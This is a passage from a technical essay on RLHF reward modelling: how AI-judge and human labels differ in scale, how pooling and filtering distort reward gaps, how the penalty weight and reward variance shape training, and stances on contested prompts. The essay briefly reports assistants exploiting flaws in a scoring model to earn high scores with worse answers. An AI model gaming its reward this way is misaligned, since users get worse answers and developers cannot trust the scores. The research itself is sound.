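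### Why an AI judge's labels have a different scale

Human votes on a pair of responses vary because people differ and because each person sometimes makes random errors. A single AI judge has only the second source of variation, and a developer can remove most of it by lowering the temperature, which makes the model's output less random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time at temperature 1, where a language model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. It cites earlier studies in which people agreed with each other on 66% of pairs from Chatbot Arena and 81% of pairs from another benchmark.

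If all pairs were equally hard, agreement of 86% would mean that the judge makes its more common choice 92% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2.5. Agreement of 66% would mean a rate of 78%, which is a log-odds of 1.3. This comparison is rough because the pairs were not the same. Judges vary even less at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a judge sorted 200 responses into categories twice and gave the same category 96.5% of the time.

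A developer who asks the judge once per pair won't see this repetition, but it still affects the reward model through similar pairs. If the judge always prefers the more detailed of two answers, its labels on such pairs are nearly unanimous and the reward model learns a large gap, even if people would split 60 to 40.

Agreement among AI judges also doesn't show that they agree with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three AI judges scored answers about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with each other far more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but each judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. These correlations are low partly because the human scores are noisy. When people's agreement is 0.09, even a judge that matched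 the true average opinion exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of three people's scores.

When people agree closely with each other, rater noise can explain little of any disagreement between them and an AI judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, the scores of nine annotators had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. However, how often a judge agrees with people depends a good deal on the task. When *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether responses broke a stated rule, the judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (88.9%).

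### Filters and corrections widen the difference

Developers often process AI labels differently from human ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues began with about a million pairs. Trained annotators labelled some of them with the help of search engines and AI tools, and AI judges labelled others after seeing similar pairs with human labels. The team then took tens of millions of public pairs that had no human labels. They kept a pair only if its existing label matched the ranking of a reward model trained on the human-verified data, and a second reward model or the AI judges also agreed.

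Suppose the labels favour the more detailed answer in 75 of 100 similar pairs and the shorter one in the other 25. If both reward models prefer detail, the filter drops those 25 pairs. The remaining labels are unanimous, so the reward gap that fits them, previously 1.10, has no finite limit. Reversing the 25 labels has the same effect. By contrast, soft labels with a target of 90% keep the gap from growing beyond 2.20, however often the judge repeats the same preference.

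Liu, Zeng and colleagues reversed some of the discarded labels, which raised their best model's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. They also noticed that the benchmark pairs tend to show a strong preference. Such tests favour a decisive model and would not penalise exaggerated reward gaps on close pairs.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, got a different result from reversing labels. They compared 13 ways of cleaning four datasets, which between them contain human and AI labels, and trained assistants on the results with DPO. Removing pairs when most of six reward models disagreed with the label gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Reversing those labels instead gave a lower reward than no cleaning on three of the four. Yeh and Li measured reward with another reward model, which may score responses much as those six do. Whichever treatment is better,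 a developer who applies it only to the AI-labelled part of a pool makes the two scales more different.

### A judge for coding and people for health advice

Suppose an AI judge labels coding prompts as consistently as the careful group in the earlier example, while human raters label health-advice prompts as consistently as the hurried group. Assume for now that the judge and the raters have the same preferences, with a strength of 1 in both subjects.

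Coding gaps are then 2 (a win probability of 88%) and health gaps are 0.5 (62%), so coding gaps are four times too large relative to health gaps. This is an error whether gaps are meant to reflect vote shares or strength of preference, because people would have split 62 to 38 on the code too. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the trained model produces the better code 98% of the time and the better health advice only 73%.

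Developers have good reasons to split labelling between people and AI by type of prompt. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found AI judges more efficient and reliable than human annotators on mathematics and code, where a tool can check the answer. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Miranda and colleagues on learning which pairs to send to people and which to an AI. When the prompt determines who labels a pair, a reward model can learn a different scale for each kind of prompt. If the harder or more subjective pairs go to people, preference strength will also differ between the two sets, and it's impossible to tell from the labels alone how much of a difference in reward gaps comes from the labeller and how much from the pairs. Sending a random sample of pairs to both would allow the labellers to be compared on the same pairs.

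### Both label the same prompts

If the same AI judge and the same people both label every kind of prompt, the reward gap learned from the merged labels falls between the gaps learned from each set alone. Its position between them depends on the share of AI labels and on the preference strength.

| Share of AI labels | Gap at strength 1 | Gap at strength 3 | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
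| 0% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 1.63 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 2.28 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 1.41 | 2.82 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.77 | 3.87 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 6.00 | 3.0 |

If all the labels came from one source, a preference three times as strong would produce a gap three times as large. Every mixture understates this ratio, and at 70% AI labels the gap is only twice as large. As with the careful and hurried groups, no constant multiplier can correct this. The share of AI labels also usually varies by subject. If the judge supplies 90% of the coding labels and 10% of the health labels, a preference of strength 1 produces a gap of 1.77 in coding and 0.61 in health, so coding gaps are still almost three times too large relative to health gaps.

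### When the judge prefers the other response

Suppose the people prefer A by 1 while the judge prefers B by 1, perhaps because it favors longer answers. The people choose A 62% of the time and the judge chooses it 12%. With equal numbers of labels, A wins 37% of the pooled comparisons, and the reward model scores B higher by 0.53.

Allowing for the judge's greater consistency doesn't help. If a developer fits one shared preference strength and correctly tells the model that the consistencies are 0.5 for people and 2 for the judge, the best fit puts B ahead by 0.78. This implies that 60% of people prefer B, but 62% actually prefer A. The correction assumes that people and the judge share a preference, which they don't. It therefore treats the more consistent labeller's votes as better evidence of that preference, and the fit ends up close to the judge's opinion.

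The reward model may also learn to reward something that neither group of raters prefers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues observed in early experiments that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as text formatting. They left this finding out of their main results because they had not studied it enough.

### What benchmark scores of merged data show

Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and another on all of them combined. The combined model averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, while the best model trained on a single dataset averaged 69.4, and that dataset is itself a mixture.

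This difference is too small to show that merging does harm. Three models they trained on similar subsets of data differed by up to 0.6 points. The deficit also comes entirely from one benchmark, RewardBench, where the combined model scored 79.5 and the model trained on the best single dataset scored 84.2. On the other six, the combined model was slightly ahead on average, 67.1 against 66.9. The experiment is better evidence that unchecked labels add little. In another of their tests, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model.

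The results on individual benchmarks suggest a difference in taste. Models trained on two datasets of votes from Chatbot Arena users ranked first and second on the benchmark of human preferences, with 69.4 and 67.1, while the model trained on all the data combined scored 65.5. The two Arena models did worse than the combined model on tests of correctness, safety and style, and averaged only 61.7 and 62.5 over all seven benchmarks.

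Apart from one category that tests ties, these benchmarks check only the order of the responses, so multiplying every coding gap by four would leave the results almost unchanged. The fall from 69.4 to 68.9 therefore can't be evidence of a scale mismatch, and a model that scores well could still have a severe one.

### Measurements that do depend on gap size

In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a separate reward model on each of five human preference datasets and compared the models' reward gaps on the same test pairs. The average gap and its spread differed considerably between models. Datasets can therefore have different reward scales even when people supplied all the labels.

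They then pooled the five datasets, drawing equally from each. The table compares the pooled model with the average of the five specialists, each tested on its own dataset. Calibration error is the average difference between the predicted win probability and the observed win rate.

| Base model | Specialists: accuracy | Pooled: accuracy | Specialists: calibration error | Pooled: calibration error |
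|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 65.5% | 62.4% | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| 2.8 billion | 66.1% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| 7 billion | 69.3% | 70.1% | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| 13 billion | 71.5% | 70.9% | 0.028 | 0.056 |

The larger models kept their accuracy after pooling, but calibration got worse at every size. A scale mismatch would produce this, but so could a difference in taste between the datasets. Averaging the scores of the five specialists worked badly, giving 58% accuracy at 7 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues attribute that to conflicting preferences. Scale may have contributed, because an average of raw scores follows whichever model has the largest gaps. If four models score A higher by 0.2 and one scores B higher by 1, the average favours B.

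Their remedy gives each dataset its own weight in the loss, recomputed for every batch. The weights are never negative, sum to 1 and make the combined gradient on the model's last layer as small as possible. If one dataset's gradient for a parameter is 2 and another's is −1, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 cancel them. The reweighted 7-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.046, which reversed somewhat less than half of the increase caused by pooling.

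Zeng and colleagues also report that better-calibrated reward models led to better assistants. With the 7-billion-parameter reward models, GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained with the reweighted model in 45% of comparisons and the other in 32%. But they trained the assistants by sampling four responses per prompt and keeping the one with the highest score, which uses only the order of the scores. The improvement must therefore have come from the reweighted model ordering the responses differently, not from a better scale.

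### Learning a weight for every label

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) compared 155,577 votes from Arena users with Gemini 3 Flash's labels for the same pairs. Gemini chose the voter's response 68% of the time. In a study cited by *The Coin Flip Judge?*, people agreed with each other on only 66% of Arena pairs. If that rate applied here, a judge who always knew the majority's choice would match a single vote between 66% and 78% of the time, depending on how the disagreement was spread across pairs. Gemini's 68% could therefore be close to the best possible rate or 10 points below it.

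One experiment compared small reward models trained on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 AI labels for other pairs, and on both together. The measure was the Bradley–Terry loss on human votes about expert prompts, which depends on the size of the gaps. Suppose that people split 62 to 38 and the model predicts 88 to 12, as in the coding example. The model ranks the pair correctly, but its loss is 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the correct prediction and 0.69 for a model that gives every pair a gap of 0.

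With every label counted equally, the human labels alone gave the lowest loss and the AI labels alone gave a much higher one. The mixture did better than the AI labels alone but no better than the human labels alone, even though it included all the human labels.

Driss and colleagues then learned a weight for each label. They started with equal weights, trained the reward model, and calculated how the loss on 3,000 separate expert pairs would change if each training label counted slightly more or less. They then adjusted the weights and repeated the process. With learned weights, the mixture gave the lowest loss of all, and the AI labels alone came close to the human ones. The test used a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 547 pairs, and the learned weights may have overfitted the 3,000 target pairs somewhat.

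Weighting individual labels can change the scale of the reward gaps. If the 25 dissenting votes in a 75 to 25 split count half as much, the gap rises from 1.10 to 1.79, and if the majority's votes count less, it shrinks. Weights can also favour labels that match the target group's taste. Driss and colleagues report only the loss for this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better-sized gaps rather than a better order. A developer could find out by using human votes to fit one multiplier to the gaps of the model trained on AI labels, then measuring the loss again. Any excess loss that remained would not be due to a uniform difference in scale.

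### Comparing the two sources on shared pairs

To separate differences in scale from differences in taste, the developer needs pairs that both sources have labelled, in the same form as the training labels. If a filter changes a judge's labels before training, the judge's raw verdicts are a poor guide to the scale of the final labels.

With enough votes, the developer can plot the judge's log-odds on each pair against the human log-odds. If the two sources differ only in consistency, the points lie on a straight line through zero, and its slope is the scale factor. The table shows what three judges would do on pairs where people prefer A by different amounts.

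| Human log-odds for A | Judge four times as consistent | Same judge, but 10% of choices are coin flips | Same judge, but it favours B for its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.89 | −2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.68 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 2.94 | 5.00 |

The first judge needs only one factor. The second follows a model that *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses for language models' choices, in which a fixed share of answers are coin flips and the rest follow Bradley–Terry. Its log-odds level off below 3, so a single factor would be too large for strong preferences or too small for weak ones. The third has the right slope but a bias of 3 in log-odds, which reverses the human choice whenever people's preference for A is weak. Pairs in which A is the longer response would form a second line, parallel to the first. Plotting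 coding and health pairs separately would also show whether each subject needs its own factor.

The plot needs many votes. Using the earlier figures, 100 votes from each source on one pair of strength 1 leave a relative error of about 45% in the ratio. Using 50 such pairs reduces the error to about 6%, but takes 5,000 human votes. Noise in the human log-odds also flattens the fitted line. If the true human log-odds vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, ordinary regression on 100 votes per pair would estimate a slope of 4 as about 3.4, so the method has to allow for errors in both sources' log-odds. For a judge at temperature 0, the log-odds on a single pair are infinite, so the developer can instead train one reward model on each source and plot their gaps on the same held-out pairs, though those gaps also depend on the length of training.

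### Scale factors, source weights and soft labels

The most direct correction puts the factor into the loss. For a label from a source with factor k,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × gap)),

with k fixed at 1 for human labels. If the shared pairs show that the judge's factor is 4, its coding labels produce a gap of 2 / 4 = 0.5, the same as the health gap. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same formula, with a noise scale in place of k, to simulate less careful labellers. Doubling the noise scale turns a 90% win rate into 75%.

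As with human groups that label different prompts, the data can't determine k unless both sources label some of the same pairs. The estimate applies only to the judge, instructions, temperature and filter that produced the labels, so a developer who replaces the judge has to estimate k again. If a filter has made one source's labels unanimous, no finite factor will fit.

Weighting the sources is simpler, but weights don't change the best-fitting gap when only one source labels a kind of prompt. If a judge provides all the coding labels and they get a quarter of the weight, the coding gap is still 2, or perhaps less if training stops after one pass through the data. If both sources label the same prompts in equal numbers, the same weight cuts the judge's share from 50% to 20% and the gap from 1.11 to 0.73. The smaller share limits the judge's influence on which responses the reward model prefers,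 as well as on the size of the gaps.

Soft labels use the judge's verdict as evidence of what a person would choose. If people agree with the judge on 68% of pairs, each verdict becomes a target of 68%, and the gap can't exceed 0.75 even when the judge's verdicts are unanimous. But a single rate treats clear and close pairs alike. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs with AI judges alone, the judges matched the original label on 75% of pairs with an objective answer and 63% of subjective ones, giving caps of 1.10 and 0.53. Giving the judges human guidance and similar labelled examples raised the match to 93% and 84%, so a developer who improves the judge has to recalculate the targets.

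Soft labels can even correct a difference in taste between people and the AI judge if the developer knows where it occurs. If people agree with the judge on only 38% of pairs where it picks the longer response, a target of 38% for those pairs reverses the reward gap. But the developer can't see this disagreement in the overall rate of 68%, so people have to label enough of these pairs for the developer to find it.

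## What smaller gaps do to training on contested prompts

When careless labels or honest disagreement shrink a reward gap, the trained policy keeps more of the reference policy's behaviour. How much more depends on the training objective.

### From a reward gap to a probability

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and that the reference policy gives A with probability p0. If the trained assistant gives A with probability p, its average score minus the penalty is, apart from a constant,

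p × gap − λ × [ p × log(p / p0) + (1 − p) × log( (1 − p) / (1 − p0) ) ].

A small increase in p raises the first part in proportion to the gap. It raises the penalty in proportion to λ times the distance between the log-odds of p and the log-odds of p0. The two effects balance when

log-odds of p = log-odds of p0 + gap / λ.

With more than two responses, the solution is the one from Rafailov and colleagues: multiply each response's reference probability by e^(score/λ) and rescale.

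From an even start with λ = 0.5, the careful and hurried groups' gaps of 2 and 0.5 add 4 and 1 to the log-odds, which gives the 98% and 73% of the coding and health example. With λ = 1 the figures are 88% and 62%, the same as the two groups' vote shares. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the policy reproduces the vote only if λ is 1 and the reference policy is even. More generally, if the gap equals the log-odds of the vote,

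final odds = starting odds × (vote odds)^(1/λ).

The table gives the probability of the raters' favourite after training, for three different starting points.

| Starting probability | Gap 2, λ = 0.5 | Gap 0.5, λ = 0.5 | Gap 2, λ = 1 | Gap 0.5, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 73% | 88% | 62% |
| 10% | 86% | 23% | 45% | 15% |
| 1% | 36% | 3% | 7% | 2% |

When the reference policy favours the other response nine to one, training at λ = 0.5 reverses that preference with the larger gap but falls well short with the smaller one. A 75% vote gives odds of three to one, which λ = 0.5 squares to nine to one, so the trained assistant would be equally likely to give either response. If half of all labels are coin flips, the vote can't exceed 75% even if all the other labels agree, so training could do no more than make the two responses equally likely.

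Without a penalty, the size of the reward gap doesn't affect which response the model ends up giving. Xiao and colleagues consider a pair where 51% of raters prefer one response. The gap is only 0.04, but maximising the reward alone produces an assistant that always gives the majority's choice.

### The reference policy's habits

Reference policies give individual texts very uneven probabilities. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found that one response was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect that length causes the difference, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each extra token has a probability of about one half, an answer ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less probable.

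Users, however, don't much care which wording they get. If every response that takes one side of a question has the same score, the formula applies to that side's total probability, which is usually less extreme than the probability of a single text. The table above is therefore more informative about an assistant's stances or its tendency to refuse than about particular sentences.

Xiao and colleagues propose removing the reference policy from the objective and instead rewarding the assistant for spreading its probability across responses. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to e^score, which matches the raters' vote whatever policy training starts from. However, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way produced nonsense. Its perplexity, which is lower for more natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. They therefore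 kept the ordinary penalty for responses that are very improbable under the reference policy. With this version, the distance between the assistant's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model.

That measure treats the reward model as correct. If hurried raters labelled the medical prompts, a policy with a perfect match would give the worse medical answer 38% of the time. The method removes the reference policy's bias but not the errors from careless rating.

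### Slower learning

Developers usually stop training long before the assistant reaches the end point in the formula, so the speed of learning also matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher*, relate it to reward variance, the variance of the scores of responses that the assistant itself generates for a prompt. With two responses,

reward variance = p × (1 − p) × gap².

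If the assistant starts out giving each of two responses half the time, a reward gap of 2 between them gives a reward variance of 1, and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.0625. If it starts out giving one of them only 1% of the time, even a gap of 2 gives a variance of about 0.04. Learning is therefore especially slow where raters are divided and the reference policy already strongly favors one response.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

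(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3).

Dividing the variance by 16 multiplies this minimum time by 2.5. In the simplest case, with two responses, one adjustable number for each and no penalty, training takes exactly four times as long to produce the same change with the gap of 0.5 as with the gap of 2.

Their second theorem concerns accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model orders correctly. A reward model can order every pair correctly and still give nearly identical scores to all the responses the assistant is likely to produce. Training on it can then be arbitrarily slow. Another reward model might get almost every pair wrong but give one good response a much higher score than the rest, and the assistant would improve quickly. (The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately.)

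To test this, they used an existing reward model as the true reward and labeled the training pairs with it. They trained five reward models on these labels, each with a different mixture of responses from the assistant and from a public dataset. They made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. Its variance was 0.11, while the other five had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The five ordered only 59 to 66% of the assistant's own responses correctly, yet a 2.8-billion-parameter assistant improved considerably faster with them than with the sixth, which ordered all of them correctly.

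Across these reward models and the true reward, the improvement after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only seven data points, and the researchers built the sixth model to have low variance. The less accurate models' advantage is also limited, because with enough training the true reward plateaued sooner under them and could fall as the assistant exploited their errors.

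Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. If a pooled reward model has gaps of 2 on programming and 0.5 on medicine, a single rescaling leaves the programming gap four times as large. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee slow learning on the medical prompts, because it uses the average reward variance over all prompts. If a tenth of the prompts have a variance of 0.0625 and the rest have 1, the average is still 0.91.

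*GoLongRL* (2026), which concerns training on several tasks at once, partly addresses this. It derives that the size of each task's contribution to the update depends on the variance of its rewards within a prompt, so tasks with high variance can dominate joint training. If the assistant's probabilities start out equal, each programming prompt would shift them four times as much as each medical prompt. If training stops when the average reward levels off, the assistant may have nearly finished learning the programming answers but not the medical ones.

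### A hidden penalty weight for each prompt

The end point of training depends on the gap and the penalty weight λ only through their ratio, so dividing every gap on a prompt by four has the same effect as multiplying λ by four on that prompt. A developer who sets λ = 0.5 and pools the two crowds' labels is in effect training with λ = 0.5 on programming and λ = 2 on medicine, a difference few developers would intend.

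Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use the same equivalence deliberately. They want an assistant that solves a problem at least once in k attempts, and they consider rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They prove that the best policy for this goal is the one that ordinary training produces if the developer multiplies the reward on each prompt by

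k × (1 − p)^(k−1),

where p is the trained assistant's success rate on that prompt. Dividing λ by the same number gives the same policy.

With k = 4 and λ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.89 on a hard problem that the reference policy solves 10% of the time. The success rate rises to 40%, compared with 45% under ordinary training. On an easy problem that the reference policy solves 90% of the time, the multiplier is 0.004. The success rate stays at about 90%, compared with 98.5% under ordinary training.

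When rewards can take values other than 0 and 1, their goal requires a multiplier that also depends on the individual response, so a separate λ for each prompt no longer reproduces it exactly. Inconsistent labels cause a similar problem. Changing λ can undo a single consistency factor, but not the uneven shrinking of reward gaps that comes from mixing careful and hurried raters.

Matrenok and colleagues worked on mathematics and code, where a developer can count the reference policy's successes before training and use them to calculate the multiplier. Developers have no comparable way to calculate it for contested prompts. A developer could set λ to 0.125 on the medical prompts and raise the better answer to 98%, but only evidence that the raters were careless would justify that change, and learned prompt scales don't provide such evidence.

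GRPO standardises rewards within each prompt, which cancels any multiplier the developer applied beforehand. A developer using GRPO has to apply the multiplier after standardising or change the penalty instead.

Some evidence suggests that reward scales differ by subject in large systems. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants with about 25 and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance and found that scores were distributed differently across task domains. To keep the 10% of newly collected prompts with the lowest scores, they first normalised the scores within each domain. Otherwise, a domain with generally low scores could have supplied most of the selection.

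They don't link these differences to the raters. Their scores came from a model that compares each answer with a reference answer. The references were verified solutions for reasoning tasks and the best of several sampled answers for other tasks, and the harder reference could explain lower scores. They also don't say whether the domains differed in score level or spread, and only a difference in spread changes the gaps. Yu and colleagues describe differences in both level and variance between datasets, but most of their rewards didn't come from raters either.

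### Restraint on value-laden prompts

When raters split 60 to 40 over how an assistant should discuss immigration, the reward gap that matches the vote is 0.41. At λ = 1, training on that gap multiplies the assistant's odds of giving the majority's preferred response over the other by 1.5. People who want gaps to show agreement think this is the right outcome. They argue that the raters have given no clear instruction, and that a company whose assistant talks to millions of people shouldn't turn a narrow majority among a few hundred workers into a uniform opinion.

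Weak pressure also limits the damage from a faulty reward model. About 90% of the new prompts that Shen, Liu and colleagues collected had scores above 0.5, which should mean the assistant's answer beat the reference. When they read the answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and had exploited flaws in the scoring. The problem was most severe at the highest scores. A developer who can't tell whether a 60 to 40 split reflects values or mistakes has some reason not to push hard in either direction.

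But a small gap leaves the assistant near the reference policy, which may be far from neutral. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of language models through training by asking them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and having GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-generated instructions, hardly changed the neutral share and raised the supportive share by 15 points. The datasets lean the same way, since 72% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

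Suppose two assistants give neutral answers 72% and 33% of the time before training and supportive answers otherwise. Raters prefer the neutral answers by 60 to 40, and λ is 0.5. After training, the first assistant is neutral 85% of the time and the second 53%, even though both were trained on the same votes. If the raters were split evenly, both assistants would keep their starting rates, which came from the fine-tuning data and not from a vote.

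Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two standard preference datasets and concluded that this changed their stances very little. The conclusion is a bit strong for some topics. On climate change, the share of supportive answers rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. On abortion, it rose by only 5 points with PPO and 11 with SimPO.

Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style. If so, the weak effect comes from a lack of pairs that compare different stances, and rater disagreement contributes little. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) gives this some support. The paper trained models towards one value at a time, using pairs from public preference data in which one response was clearly closer to that value. It used 4,000 such pairs for each of 49 values and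 dropped the other values on its list because the data contained too few pairs for them.

To supply the missing comparisons, Bhatia and colleagues generated one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts and always labelled the same side as preferred. This left no disagreement to shrink the gaps, but PPO still shifted the model's supportive share on immigration by at most 2 points. They attribute this to the penalty, and a smaller λ produced larger shifts. Low reward variance may also have contributed. PPO learns from responses the assistant generates itself, so an assistant that almost never opposes immigration gives PPO few opposing answers to reward.

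DPO, which learns from the supplied pairs, raised the supportive share by 53 points when the labels favoured support. When they favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards it. Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller λ kept the DPO model closer to the reference policy, although the formula for the end point implies that it should move the model further away. Short training can explain this difference, because the initial gradient from each label on the assistant's log-probabilities is proportional to λ. With a small λ, the model therefore starts more slowly towards a more distant end point.

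So the starting model's values can survive preference training even when the reward gaps are large. Those who defend restraint can reply that an assistant's stance is better decided by fine-tuning data, which someone chooses on purpose, than by a vote among labellers. Bhatia and colleagues recommend more care with fine-tuning data for much the same reason. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The scores were very similar on tests of refusals, harmful requests and cheating, but the tests didn't cover political or moral opinions, and the researchers don't extend the finding to other model families.

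The reply assumes that developers know what their fine-tuning data teaches. WildChat and Alpaca were built to teach models to follow instructions, and their stances were a side effect. Such side effects are also hard to fix afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

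A developer can also change what the assistant is rewarded for. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state how a group of people would divide over an ambiguous question. One of their datasets, ChaosNLI, has 100 judgments per item on whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how far the model's stated shares were from the real ones (0 is a perfect match) and how often its top answer matched the majority's.

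| Reward used in training | Distance from the raters' shares | Accuracy on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.375 | 60% |
| Match the majority label | 0.477 | 70% |
| Match the raters' shares | 0.192 | 74% |
| Match the raters' shares, weighted by disagreement | 0.181 | 77% |

Rewarding the majority label made the model better at naming the majority and worse at describing how raters were divided, which is the harm that defenders of restraint worry about. But the best results came from strongly training the model to match the actual share of raters who chose each label, and the untrained model did much worse. For an assistant, the equivalent might be an answer that fairly describes how people disagree.

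The last row is harder to interpret because the improvement over the unweighted version may be variation between training runs. The weight is the same for every response to an item, and Wu and colleagues standardise rewards within each item, as is usual in GRPO. This cancels the weight except on items where the raters are nearly unanimous.

Leaving the reward gap small seems right to me only where careful people disagree and the developer has checked which stances the assistant takes before preference training. The developer can do this with little work by sampling the reference policy's answers to a few hundred contested prompts, sorting them by stance and comparing each stance's share with the raters' votes. If the answers are lopsided, a gap near zero will preserve the imbalance. Where the gap is small because the raters were careless, as on the medical prompts, there is no justification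 for leaving it small.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Several groups have added errors to preference labels and measured the trained assistant. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO's score fell from 877 with clean labels to 729 at a noise level of 0.3 and 400 at 0.6. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), the assistant's win rate also fell as errors increased, but one variant became slightly more accurate at ordering held-out pairs, so accuracy alone would not have shown the decline. Both experiments applied the same level of error throughout the data, as Shen, Sharma and Qin did with their reward models. No published experiment appears to vary the consistency of labels by subject and then measure the assistant.

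Such an experiment could use simulated raters. An existing reward model would supply the true preference strengths, and the researchers would draw labels with a consistency of 2 or 0.5. They would train four pooled reward models on the same programming and medical pairs:

- careful labels on both subjects
- hurried labels on both subjects
- careful labels on programming and hurried labels on medicine
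- hurried labels on programming and careful labels on medicine

They would then train an assistant on each reward model from the same reference policy, with the same λ and without standardising rewards within prompts. They would measure how much the true reward rises in each subject and how far the assistant departs from the reference policy. If label consistency matters, the subject with hurried labels should improve less in both mixed conditions. Swapping which subject has the hurried labels would separate this effect from any difference in difficulty between the subjects.

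A fifth assistant would train on the third reward model with λ divided by four on the medical prompts. If it did as well as the assistant trained on careful labels, the hurried labels did harm only by shrinking the gaps. Otherwise, they also damaged the order of the responses, which rescaling can't repair. Repeating the experiment with GRPO would show how much standardising the rewards reduces the problem by itself.

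The value-laden prompts need real raters and two reference policies with different starting stances, such as one fine-tuned on WildChat and one on Alpaca. Both policies would train on the same reward model. Comparing the difference between their stances before and after training would measure how much the raters determined the outcome, though not how much they should.

The researchers would need about 1,600 test prompts per assistant and subject to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference of 5 percentage points in how often two assistants give the better response. This assumes the rates are near one half. They would also need several training runs per condition, because two runs on identical data could easily differ by that much.

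## Carrying win probabilities over to a different group of raters

A reward gap of 1.5 means that 82% of raters prefer the higher-scoring response, but only if those raters resemble the people whose choices trained the reward model. A company that trained on contractors' labels may want to know what hospital staff, or users in another country, would choose. It can find out only by collecting some choices from the new group, and how it should correct the win probabilities depends on how that group differs from the contractors.

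### How a new group can differ

Suppose the higher-scoring response wins only 71% of the new group's votes on pairs with a gap of 1.5. The new raters may want the same things as the old ones but make more random errors. They may have different values and so prefer the lower-scoring response on some pairs. Or they may ask about subjects on which the reward model is less accurate. The table gives an example of each.

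| What changed | How often the higher-scoring response wins | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 71% on every pair | 71% |
| Values | 82% on five pairs out of six, 18% on the sixth | 71% |
| Prompts | 82% on familiar subjects, 60% on the unfamiliar half | 71% |

A developer who looks only at the overall rate can't tell these groups apart, and predicting 71% for every pair is right only for the less consistent group.

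### Multiplying every gap by one factor

If only consistency has changed, one number k repairs every prediction:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × gap)).

The method in an earlier section includes such a factor in the training loss for each source of labels. Here the developer fits the factor after training, without changing the reward model. With k = 0.6, the reward gap of 1.5 becomes 0.9, and the predicted win probability falls from 82% to 71%.

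To fit k, the developer collects choices from the new group, computes the reward gap of each pair and picks the k that gives the lowest Bradley–Terry loss. If every pair has a gap of 1.5 and the higher-scoring response wins 284 of 400 comparisons, the log-odds are 0.90 and k is 0.90 / 1.5 = 0.60. The standard error of this estimate is

1 / √( n × gap² × P × (1 − P) ) = 1 / √( 400 × 2.25 × 0.71 × 0.29 ) ≈ 0.07,

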